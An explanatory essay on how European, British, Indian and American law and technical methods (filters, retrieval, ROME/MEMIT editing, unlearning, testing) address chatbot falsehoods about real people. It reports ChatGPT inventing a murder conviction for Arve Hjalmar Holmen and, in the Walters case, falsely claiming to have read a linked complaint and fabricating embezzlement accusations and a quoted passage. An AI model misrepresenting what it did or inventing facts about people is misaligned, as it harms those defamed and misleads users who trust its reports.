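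The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that the company had failed to report the leak, had not shown a legal basis for training its models, had informed people poorly, had not checked users' ages and had not run the information campaign the authority had ordered. The fine did not cover inaccuracy, which the Garante regarded as a continuing violation. OpenAI had had an establishment in Ireland since February 2024, and under the one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads cross-border cases. The Garante therefore sent the accuracy charge to Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

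Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the rest of the decision on 18 March 2026. The Garante had kept for itself the violations that it considered finished before OpenAI was established in Ireland, but the judge found no legal basis for dividing the case this way. In her view, an authority that has not reached a final decision must hand over the whole proceeding when the company acquires a main establishment elsewhere in Europe. She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules, a point that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed in a commentary reported by PPC Land.

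On this reading, a company can move a case to another country by opening an office there during the investigation. Authorities elsewhere keep only limited powers, such as urgent provisional measures. The 2023 order was such a measure, and it led OpenAI to introduce a correction procedure within weeks. The fine came another year and a half later, without a ruling on accuracy.

### A wrong date of birth

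Łukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, complained to the Polish data-protection authority in 2023 after finding errors in a biography ChatGPT had written of him. He asked the authority to make OpenAI honour his rights of access and rectification, and argued that the GDPR's one-stop shop did not apply.

In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian organization that brings data-protection cases, filed a complaint with the Austrian data-protection authority because ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint did not name him, but Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the person. He had asked OpenAI to stop the error, and the company had said this was impossible. OpenAI also did not disclose what data had led to the wrong date or where it came from, although Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to any available information about the source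 of their data.

OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the date, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. By noyb's account, such a block would have stopped ChatGPT from giving any information about Schrems, not just the wrong date.

The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows how slowly the complaint moved, even though a birth certificate would have settled the facts. In May 2024 the Austrian authority tried conciliation and said it would send the complaint to Ireland if that failed. In June OpenAI sent Schrems an answer to his access request, which noyb considered incomplete. In July the authority refused to let noyb inspect a letter from OpenAI, then conceded in August that the letter was not confidential. In September it decided that the case was not Austria's alone. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland on 20 January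 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed it, and was still pending in late 2025.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that two of his sons, aged seven and ten, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder their brother. No one had ever accused Holmen of a crime. According to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him, he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap ChatGPT gave between the two boys was close to the real one.

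heise online compares the case with that of a court reporter whom a chatbot turned into a criminal by mixing him up with the people he had written about. In the reporter's case the model at least had a source to misread. The true details about Holmen made an invention without any source more believable, and he feared that readers would think there was "no smoke without fire".

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb asked Datatilsynet, Norway's data-protection authority, to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model so that it gave accurate results about him. It also asked Datatilsynet to restrict the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. The complaint relies on the accuracy principle in Article 5 and does not invoke Article 16. A decision might therefore clarify what precautions a company must take, but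 not exactly what an individual can demand.

OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case and researching ways to reduce hallucinations, The Decoder reported. Its terms already warned users that output might not accurately reflect real people. A noyb lawyer quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre objected that a company cannot "just spread false information" and then add a small disclaimer that it may be untrue.

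By the time noyb filed the complaint, the accusation had stopped appearing. OpenAI had introduced a model that searched the web, and noyb accepted that this made the accusation less likely to recur, but the old conversation remained. An unrelated product update may thus have given Holmen most of what he needed, but it gives him no assurance about the next model or a version without web search.

In its complaint, noyb also tried to keep the case out of Ireland. It described OpenAI's Dublin office as a sales operation, citing a LinkedIn search that found 22 employees, and argued that the decisions about the model were made in the United States. According to noyb's case page, the Irish commission was nonetheless the lead authority by June 2025, and the complaint was still pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing. OpenAI had one month to answer Holmen, but the GDPR sets no deadline for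 an authority's decision. The complainant can go to court if the authority neither deals with the complaint nor reports on its progress within three months. Procedural rules that the EU adopted in November 2025 will normally limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, but they apply only from 2027.

### What the regulators require of a chatbot

While these cases were pending, the authorities published general positions. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities agree on common interpretations, had set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not necessarily to provide accurate facts, and that the model's probabilistic nature can lead to biased or invented output. But it also observed that users are likely to take the answers as accurate, and it concluded that warnings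 about unreliability are necessary for transparency but do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

The taskforce also ruled out technical impossibility as a general excuse for not complying with the GDPR. It noted that OpenAI steered people towards erasure when rectification was not feasible, and asked the company to keep improving its procedures. It did not say whether erasure was an adequate substitute.

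The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), puts more weight on how people use a model. In a 2024 consultation, it distinguished the legal principle of accuracy from statistical accuracy, meaning how often a system gives the right answer. A model that helps game designers invent plots need not produce true statements, but accuracy matters more when users rely on a model for information or to make decisions about people. The ICO therefore said that developers should find out how people use their models, explain the models' limits clearly and prevent unsuitable uses.

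This approach is sensible for specialized tools but harder to apply to a general chatbot, which people may use both to write a crime novel and to check a job applicant. The company chooses and advertises the product's purpose, so its advertisements should count for more than the small print. If a company recommends its chatbot for research, it cannot plausibly treat answers to questions like "Who is this man?" as fiction.

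*Beyond Accuracy* by Li, Yi and Chen (2025) reports that Sweden's data-protection authority recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. Li, Yi and Chen also warn of an "accuracy paradox", in which people trust a more accurate system more and so check less for its remaining errors. Retrieval may make false claims of a criminal conviction rarer, but readers will be more inclined to believe those that remain. This is a reason to give individuals an effective way to complain even as average error rates fall.

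### Does the model contain the data?

In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection commissioner published a discussion paper arguing that large language models do not store personal data. Training splits text into fragments and turns the relationships between them into numbers, and on this view none of those numbers is information about a particular person. Storing a model would therefore not count as processing personal data, and the rights of access, rectification and erasure would not apply to the model itself, though they would still apply to a service's inputs and outputs. OpenAI had made a similar argument at its hearing before the Garante in April 2024, saying that data "dematerialize" when the company converts them into tokens for training.

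The thesis fits invented statements well, since no part of the model contains a statement of Holmen's supposed crime, but it fits memorized text poorly. Anyone with the right program can recover the text in a compressed file, even though the file contains no readable sentences. Researchers have extracted names and contact details from language models, and in November 2025 a Munich court held in a copyright case against OpenAI that the company's models contained song lyrics that users could retrieve with simple prompts.

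The European Data Protection Board took a middle position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish commission's request. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, an authority must find it very unlikely that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain them through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used. The authority must examine each model separately and can ask the developer for documents and the results of attacks on the model. The board also mentioned that developers could let people report memorized data, as a voluntary safeguard.

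This test concerns data that went into the model. The murder story was not part of that data, so it is not evidence that the model stored anything about Holmen. His hometown and the number of his sons might be, unless the model got them right by chance. The Decoder noted that it was unclear where ChatGPT had obtained the correct details. Under the board's approach, Holmen could therefore have a stronger claim to have true facts about him removed from the model than to have the false story corrected, because that story exists only in the model's answers.

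If the false data lie only in the output, the company can delete or annotate the stored conversation, but the model may repeat the claim in future answers. Article 16 is a poor fit for those answers because nobody can rectify a sentence that the model has not yet generated. The individual has to rely instead on Article 5, which requires reasonable steps in advance, and on Article 25, which requires a controller to build data protection into its systems. A company that knows about a particular false accusation can reasonably be expected to do more than one that knows only that its model makes mistakes.

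Under the Hamburg view, developers thus have no duty to retrain a model, but they must still control the service's answers. This view also moves responsibility towards whoever operates the service. Bellemans and colleagues note that control over training data, weights and prompts varies depending on whether a model is used directly, fine-tuned, or built into an application or agent. A recruitment firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model may be the controller of the chatbot's answers. The firm cannot retrain the model, but it can check what the chatbot tells employers.

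### Does blocking an answer rectify it?

If further training fails, the last step in OpenAI's procedure is to filter the model's output. Even a perfect filter raises the legal question of whether blocking information about a person satisfies that person's request to correct it.

The law offers some support for accepting a filter as a remedy. Article 5 requires controllers to see that inaccurate data are "erased or rectified", without ranking the two. The Garante's 2023 order expressly allowed deletion where correction was impossible. *Google Spain* accepted delisting, which left the newspaper's page untouched. And if the Hamburg authority is right that the model contains no personal data, the inaccuracy can arise only in the output, which is what a filter controls.

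The GDPR's text also offers a good argument for the other side. Rectification and erasure are rights in separate articles, and a person who asks for one has not asked for the other. Recital 67, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, lists making data unavailable to users as a way of restricting them. If the model contains the false information, a filter looks like a restriction under Article 18. That article mainly provides a temporary measure while the controller checks a fact, so a controller that has confirmed the error must still correct or erase it.

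The remedy a person needs depends on whether there is a true statement to replace the false one. For Holmen, blocking the false accusation that he murdered his sons would be enough, provided that it did not return in other words. An answer saying that he did not murder them would not help him further. Blocking his whole name would do no great harm to anyone else, since the public knows little about him, but it would affect other people with the same name.

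ChatGPT could have given Schrems's correct birth date and said that Hood had reported the bribery. A company that instead blocks such a person's name erases information without correcting it. Blocking only the wrong date preserves the rest, but readers still don't learn the correct date.

Two dentists who share a name need a third kind of correction. The company should attach the disciplinary record to the right dentist, or have the model's output state that it is unclear which one the user means. A filter that looks only for the name cannot do either. The company should not delete or rewrite the record, because it is true of one of the dentists.

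Whether a block is called erasure or rectification also affects the public's access to information. If it counts as erasure, the company must first consider whether freedom of expression justifies keeping the information. Article 16, on rectification, contains no such exception, so a company that calls the same block a rectification could skip that step. Suppose a politician proves that ChatGPT gave the wrong year for a conviction. Correcting the year would leave the conviction visible, but blocking the politician's name would hide it, even though the complaint did not dispute the conviction. Regulators should therefore judge a measure by what it removes, whatever the company calls it.

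OpenAI's 2024 claim that correction was impossible is also harder to sustain now that chatbots can use retrieval. A company can keep a short verified entry, such as a date of birth, and give it to the model whenever a user asks about that person. The entry is an ordinary record that the person can check and the company can rectify. This does not change the model's weights, and the model may still ignore the entry, but it comes closer to rectification under Article 16 than a blank answer does. A filter would be reasonable when there is no correct information to substitute or when the person prefers that the chatbot give no answer, but otherwise only as a stopgap.

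### The digital omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package amending several digital laws. It wanted to state expressly that companies may rely on a legitimate interest, instead of consent, to develop and operate AI with personal data. It also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person it concerns. The narrower definition might have strengthened the argument that a model's weights contain no personal data.

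The member states changed their position on the package during the negotiations. In March, EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to drop the new definition of personal data. In April, a second text explicitly rejected the article on AI, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The governments restored the article in the position they agreed on 21 October, which is set out in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*, the article would let companies process personal data for AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, which many already claim although its legality is disputed. The governments kept the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states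 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

In *AI* (2026), the privacy organization noyb called the Council's position "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. The dispute is mainly about whether companies may train on people's data. A firmer legal basis for training would make it harder to demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful. It would not by itself excuse inaccurate answers, because the accuracy principle applies whatever the legal basis. People can also object to processing that rests on a legitimate interest, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

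The Commission's proposal would also let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might use this against someone seeking old conversations as evidence for a libel claim. The proposal is not yet law. Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, after which Parliament must negotiate with the governments.

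### India's narrower right

Section 12 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 also gives people a right to correct, complete, update and erase their data, but only data that they provided voluntarily or agreed to let the company process. Someone who registers with a chatbot can correct their account details, but section 12 would probably not help a man like Holmen, who never consented to the company collecting web pages about him or inventing a conviction.

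The act also exempts data that people have made public themselves, for instance in a blog post. It requires companies to ensure that personal data are accurate if they are likely to use the data to make a decision affecting the person, or to disclose the data to another organization for processing. A false answer to an employer might fall under this duty, but the person would have to persuade India's Data Protection Board that the duty covers generated text. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat generated information as a separate category because it raises questions about accuracy and legal basis that collected records do not. Under rules published in November 2025, most duties towards individuals take effect only after 18 months.

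Unlike the GDPR, the Indian act also places duties on the people who complain. They must supply only verifiably authentic information when they ask for a correction or erasure, and they may not file false or frivolous grievances. The penalty for a breach is up to 10,000 rupees, a little under €100. This may worry an honest person who cannot document that something never happened.

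## 2022 to 2026: attempts to correct the model itself

OpenAI told Max Schrems in 2024 that it could not correct his date of birth in ChatGPT. Researchers had shown in 2022 how to change a single fact in the weights of a small language model, but such changes proved unreliable in later tests. Most of the other options available to companies change the model's input or output rather than its weights.

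### Where a company can intervene

A company that learns of a false output should first look for the cause. It can ask the model the same question many times with retrieval switched off, then again with it on. If the false claim appears only with retrieval, the model is probably repeating or misreading a web page. If it also appears without retrieval, it comes from the weights.

The publisher of a false page can correct it, which helps every AI service that later retrieves the page. An AI company can only ask the publisher to do this, and the correction does not change a model already trained on the old version.

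The company controls what its own service retrieves, so it can exclude a false page or add a short verified entry about the person. This is the closest equivalent to delisting a search result. Web search probably made the accusation against Arve Hjalmar Holmen less likely to recur. But retrieval helps only when the service uses it, and it also lets in pages that somebody has planted.

Most chatbots also put hidden instructions before the user's question. A company could add a sentence there saying that Brian Hood reported the bribery at Note Printing Australia and has no conviction for it. It should add the sentence only when a question mentions Hood, because including thousands of corrections in every request would make each one longer and more expensive. The model will usually follow such an instruction, but it isn't guaranteed to.

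An output filter that matches a name is simple to build, but one that recognizes a particular accusation in any wording needs a second model, which costs more to run and makes mistakes too.

There are two ways to change the weights of an existing model. Model editing calculates a small change that makes the model give a chosen answer. The survey *SoK* (2025) defines unlearning as removing the influence of particular training data without full retraining.

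Finally, the company can remove false pages from the training data for its next model, or add accurate ones. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard for removing data but says it takes too much computing power for modern language models. No company would retrain a model for one complaint. Cleaner data would also do little for Holmen, because no page contained the accusation against him.

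The estimates in this table are rough, since companies publish little about how they handle individual complaints.

| Measure | Cost | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the source page | Low; the publisher does the work | Days, or never if the publisher refuses | Every service that retrieves the page | Few |
| Change the retrieved material | Low | Hours to days | Answers that use retrieval in one company's service | Excluding a page also hides its accurate parts |
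| Add an instruction | Low for one person, higher as the list grows | Hours | Products that include the instruction | The answer may mention an accusation the user had never heard of |
| Filter the output | Low for a name, higher for an accusation in any wording | Hours for a name, longer for an accusation | Products behind the filter | Lost true answers, harm to namesakes |
| Edit the weights or unlearn | Little computing, much testing | Days to weeks | Every product that uses the changed weights | New errors about related facts, other people or other languages |
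| Change the next model's training data | Very high for one complaint, low within a planned run | Months | Every product that uses the new model | Hard to predict; older models stay the same |

### The names that ended a chat

OpenAI's use of a name filter became widely known in late 2024, when people discovered by accident that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that it displayed an error message and ended the chat, forcing users to open a new one. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Zittrain is a law professor at Harvard, and Scorza was then on the board of Italy's data-protection authority.

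A report in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user, and says that Hood's name was probably the first on the filter's list. TechSpot links the blocks on Hood and Turley to the false accusations against them.

The filter applied regardless of what ChatGPT was saying about the person. According to 404 Media, typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left produced the same error.

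However, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the filter affected only OpenAI's consumer apps, not the API through which other companies use its models. If a model still generated the false story about Hood, a recruitment firm using the API could have received it.

Much of the harm fell on people who had never complained. 404 Media pointed out that nobody could tell which David Mayer the block concerned, and OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Blocks Certain Names, Raising Concerns Over AI Content Filters* mentions disruption to users such as teachers and developers. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have ChatGPT sort the class list, and a job applicant called David Faber could not have it revise his CV. The error message gave them no reason and no way to appeal. When TechSpot published its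 report, ChatGPT could use David Mayer's name again but not the other five.

A name filter can also help people disrupt the service, a potential vulnerability mentioned in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 855*. For example, the owner of a web page could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from summarizing the page.

Whether or not it complies with the GDPR, blocking a name is defensible for a few days while the company builds a more precise filter, but Hood's name had been blocked for more than a year. A more precise filter would look for the accusation together with details that identify the person, such as Hood's town or former employer, and would remove one sentence without ending the chat. It would let through more false statements than a block on the name, but it would not affect most people who share the name.

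### Editing a single fact

An edit to a model's weights reaches every product that uses the model, including those that connect through an API. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a method for such edits called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

First they looked for the place where the model retrieves a fact. They gave it the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal values and the probability it gave to "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the values representing the name, which usually made the answer wrong. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring one internal value at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage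 points. Restoring a single value in a middle layer, at the last word fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

This suggested that certain middle layers work like a lookup table. A vector *k* (a list of numbers) represents the subject, and multiplying it by the layer's weight matrix *W* gives a vector *v* that encodes the information stored about that subject. ROME changes one entry in three steps.

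1. It runs the model on the subject's name after various short texts and averages the results to get the subject's vector, *k\**.
2. It searches for a vector *v\** that makes the model give the new answer but still describe the subject in much the same way otherwise.
3. It changes the matrix so that *k\** leads to *v\**, while disturbing other entries as little as possible. The new matrix is *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ. Here *C* summarizes the subject vectors that the layer normally receives, and Λ is proportional to the difference between *v\** and the old result, *Wk\**.

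The researchers tested ROME with deliberately false facts, so that the new answer could not have come from the model's earlier training. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one essentially every time, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the question. When they asked about similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was the more probable one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

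ROME has two limits that matter for people who want a correction. First, it works in only one direction. Editing the answer to "Who is Brian Hood?" might not change the answer to "Who went to jail over the Note Printing Australia bribery?" Second, the model fills in details around the new fact. After an edit changed physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will generate plausible new claims that are likely to be false.

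ROME also handles only one fact at a time, and applying it repeatedly damages the model. A second method, MEMIT, avoids much of this damage by calculating many edits together and spreading them over several layers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the questions were rephrased. ROME scored about 50% on both measures.

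The 10,000 edits took 7.44 hours, or less than three seconds each, so each edit takes little computing. But the model's score on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. If a company corrected thousands of people's biographies this way, it could introduce errors into other people's.

### Facts that follow from the edited one

If a model is edited to describe Hood as the person who exposed the bribery, it should also stop generating the claim that he spent 30 months in jail. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of whether editing a fact changes related facts as it should. The test uses 2,000 recent true facts and 2,000 artificial changes.

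One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The test then checks six things:

- whether the model draws the logical conclusions, for instance that the new sibling also has Prince as a sibling;
- whether it can combine the edit with facts about the new sibling, such as their profession;
- whether it can get to the edit from another starting point, such as the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records;
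- whether the edit also works for Prince's full name;
- whether the model still knows his other siblings;
- whether unrelated facts, such as who his mother is, stay the same.

The researchers counted only edits that had worked when they asked about the new fact directly, and only related facts that the model had known before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, averaged between 38% and 66% on the related facts. They did well on alternative names but often badly on logical conclusions. GPT-J edited with ROME got 53.8% of the logical conclusions right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. *ChainEdit* (2025), which tries to improve on these results, also describes logical conclusions as the hardest category.

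Cohen and colleagues examined samples of 200 failures for several models. In at least 68% of them, the model replaced the old answer with a new wrong one, produced unrelated text or said the answer was unknown. A company that checks only whether the original accusation is gone would miss the new errors.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. On the open model LLaMA, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. With this method, GPT-3 got only 31% to 69% of the logical conclusions right, partly because it often declined to answer, which is a fairly good outcome for someone facing a false accusation. These results favour a verified entry or an added instruction over editing the weights, at least in products where the company controls the prompt.

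### Tests closer to everyday use

Most early tests were easier than ordinary use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected questions that three open models had answered wrongly, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern had married. They used six methods to edit the right answers into the models, then asked again. The average success rate on Llama 2 was 38.5%, compared with the rates of around 96% that earlier studies had reported.

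The difference came mainly from how researchers had scored the answers. In earlier tests, they fed the model each correct word of the answer before it predicted the next, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also ignored any text beyond the expected length of the answer. Edited models often began with the right answer and continued with repetitions or falsehoods. With one method on Llama 3, success fell from 100% to 20.2% when researchers judged the whole answer. Such an edit would do little for Hood if the model described him correctly at first and then said he had gone to jail.

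Complaints also arrive one after another, so a company may need to edit its model repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in succession, the average success rate fell to about 10%, and later edits disrupted earlier ones. Models also lost much of their unrelated knowledge. MEMIT worked best when the researchers made all the edits at once, so a company could save up complaints and process them together. But even the best arrangement had a success rate below 30% for 1,000 edits on Llama 3.

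*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) tested editing methods on more than 6,000 real hallucinations across 26 topics and found that most had limited success on all five of its measures, including rephrased questions and effects on other facts. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) lists further risks, such as models applying an edit too widely or giving inconsistent answers, and notes that people could use the same methods to insert falsehoods.

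Yang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion weights. Editing may work better on the much larger models behind commercial chatbots, since ROME did better as models grew in RippleEdits. But until a company publishes results showing this, it should not tell a complainant that editing has solved the problem.

### Unlearning a person

Editing requires a new fact to replace the old one, so it suits Hood better than Holmen. Unlearning seems a more natural fit for Holmen. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse by adjusting the weights to make a given text less probable. Developers usually also train the model on other text so that it does not forget too much.

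TOFU, a common test, involves training a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors and then trying to make it forget some of them. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) uses this test to compare nine methods on a version of Llama 2. Before unlearning, the model assigned a probability of 0.99 to the answers it was supposed to forget. Gradient ascent reduced this to 0.0009 but also lowered the model's general usefulness score from 0.63 to 0.57. MEMIT hardly affected usefulness but reduced the probability only to 0.41. The paper's new method reduced it to 0.15, also with little loss of usefulness.

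The paper also reports that making a model forget Jackie Chan after Bruce Lee did not significantly weaken its forgetting of Lee. But this test involved far fewer requests than the 1,000 edits that caused such damage in Yang's tests.

It is hard to define what the model should forget. A complainant can describe one false answer, but *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) notes that many methods meant to make a model forget a whole person remove only the examples on the developer's list. Forgetting everything about someone like Hood would also be wrong. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) gives a more precise aim using an invented writer, Avery Collins: the model should forget that Collins works at Northbridge University but still answer that Collins writes in Spanish.

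Even when a model stops answering direct questions, it may keep the underlying associations. *ShadowBench* (2026) made Qwen3-8B forget well-known and lesser-known people in technology, sports and entertainment. Direct recall fell, but the model still scored between 36.6% and 90.0% on the benchmark's "shadow" tests, where a low score means successful forgetting. The paper concludes that users could still deduce the supposedly forgotten facts. In Hood's case, a question about "the former finance chief of Note Printing Australia" might bring back an accusation that no longer appears under his name.

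Invented accusations pose a more basic problem, because a model that forgot everything about Holmen might invent another biography of him. He needs a model that declines to answer. One of the nine methods, preference optimization, trains the model to reply that it does not know. It had the best overall score in the comparison, although the answers the model was meant to forget kept a probability of 0.35.

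### Testing whether a correction worked

Suppose that a company has taken one of these measures and asks 300 independent questions similar to those users ask, and none of the answers contains the false statement. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound after *n* answers without the false statement is roughly 3/*n*, here 3/300.

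If users ask about the person one million times a year, an error rate of 1% would mean 10,000 false answers. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot show this. To lower the bound to ten false answers a year, the company would need 300,000 test answers with no errors. For a plumber whom 200 people look up each year, the original 300 questions would bound the expected number at about two.

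The company should also ask the questions before it changes anything, to measure how often the falsehood already appears. If it appeared in 2% of answers, an unimproved model would have only about a 0.2% chance of giving 300 answers without it. If it appeared in 0.5%, the chance would be about 22%, and a clean test would be weak evidence that the measure had worked. A grading program can also miss errors. If it misses half of the false answers, the upper bound on their rate doubles to 2%.

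The calculation applies only to the kinds of questions tested. Asking "Who is Brian Hood?" 300 times shows only how the model responds to that wording. Even a small change in wording can matter. When Yang and colleagues put an ordinary task instruction before their test questions, one editing method's score on Llama 3 fell from 99.8% to 41.2%. The test should include questions about Hood's career, his former employer and the bribery case, as well as requests for a short biography.

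Unlearning also needs to be tested separately in each language. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning mostly affected the language in which the researchers carried it out, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports more transfer between related languages in three families of models, but transfer could weaken substantially across languages and scripts. It also depended on direction, so even if unlearning in English carried over to Hindi, unlearning in Hindi might not carry over to English.

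The side effects can appear in other languages too. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), researchers made a model unlearn facts in Arabic, then measured how well it could still use the knowledge it was supposed to keep. The score was 0.596 in Arabic but averaged 0.030 in the other languages. A company that tested only in Arabic would have missed most of the damage. Languages with little training text need particular attention, as the lawsuit test in *Apertus 1.5* showed.

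The company needs 300 clean answers in each language to get the upper bound for that language down to 1%. If it spreads 300 questions evenly over ten languages, it gets at most 30 clean answers in each, which give an upper bound of about 10%.

Finally, the company has to repeat the test whenever it replaces the model. An edit to the old weights does not carry over to a model trained from scratch. A filter can stay in place, but the new model may word the accusation in a way the filter does not catch. Software developers routinely keep a test for every bug they fix and rerun it before each release. An AI company could do the same with corrected accusations, though it would have to keep a confidential list of them.

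Companies can supplement these tests by measuring probabilities directly. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) compares the probability of a statement about a person with that of similar statements containing other values, using several wordings and adjusting for people with similar names. Staufer applied the method to 200 people and 15 models, and found that models had memorized more about people with a larger presence on the web. The data set's 243 types of fact include "convicted of", so a company could check whether its model still associates Hood with bribery more strongly than with other crimes. This can reveal an association that might not appear in the answers to 300 ordinary questions, but it does not show how often users will see the accusation.

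## 2025: the first American judgment, Walters v. OpenAI

Changing a model or filtering its output may stop a false statement from recurring, but it doesn't compensate anyone for harm already done. In the United States, getting compensation usually requires suing for defamation. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in June 2023 and lost in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his lawsuit as apparently the first over a chatbot's defamatory output.

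### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation is state law, but the First Amendment limits what the states may do. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, lists the four elements of libel in Georgia, which resemble those in other states:

1. a false and defamatory statement about the claimant;
2. communication to a third party, without a legal privilege such as the one that protects witnesses in court;
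3. fault by the defendant, amounting at least to negligence;
4. financial harm, unless the statement is of a kind that the law treats as harmful in itself, such as an accusation of crime or of dishonesty at work.

The statement must also be one that a reader could reasonably understand as describing actual facts.

A private person normally has to show only negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not".

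Some people are public figures for all purposes because they are household names. Many more are public figures only for a particular controversy they took part in. Richard Jewell, the security guard who discovered a bomb in Atlanta's Olympic Park in 1996, gave interviews that millions of people saw, but a Georgia court treated him as a public figure only on the subject of the park's safety.

If the statement concerns a public matter, even private claimants must prove actual malice to recover presumed damages, which a jury awards without proof of a particular loss, or punitive damages.

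### What Riehl asked and what ChatGPT invented

Frederick Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a news site about guns, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He and Walters had been friends for more than a decade. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Bob Ferguson, then the attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigation of the group. Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint and asked ChatGPT for a summary.

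OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what happened from the chat logs. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them correctly. He then opened a new chat, entered the complaint's web address instead of its text and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations. His version of ChatGPT could not open web pages, and it replied that it had no internet access. Riehl entered the address again, alone. ChatGPT now claimed to have reviewed the document and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzlement. Riehl gave the address a third time and asked whether ChatGPT could read the document. It answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

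ChatGPT wrote that Walters had taken the foundation's money for personal expenses and manipulated bank statements to hide it. When Riehl asked for the relevant passage, ChatGPT produced one. It later generated an entire complaint with a wrong case number, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer or finance chief, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

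Riehl had received several warnings. He had twice accepted terms of use in which OpenAI said that output might not accurately reflect real people or facts. A line below the text box repeated the point throughout the chat. When he asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He had also used ChatGPT for months and knew that some of its answers were "flat-out fictional".

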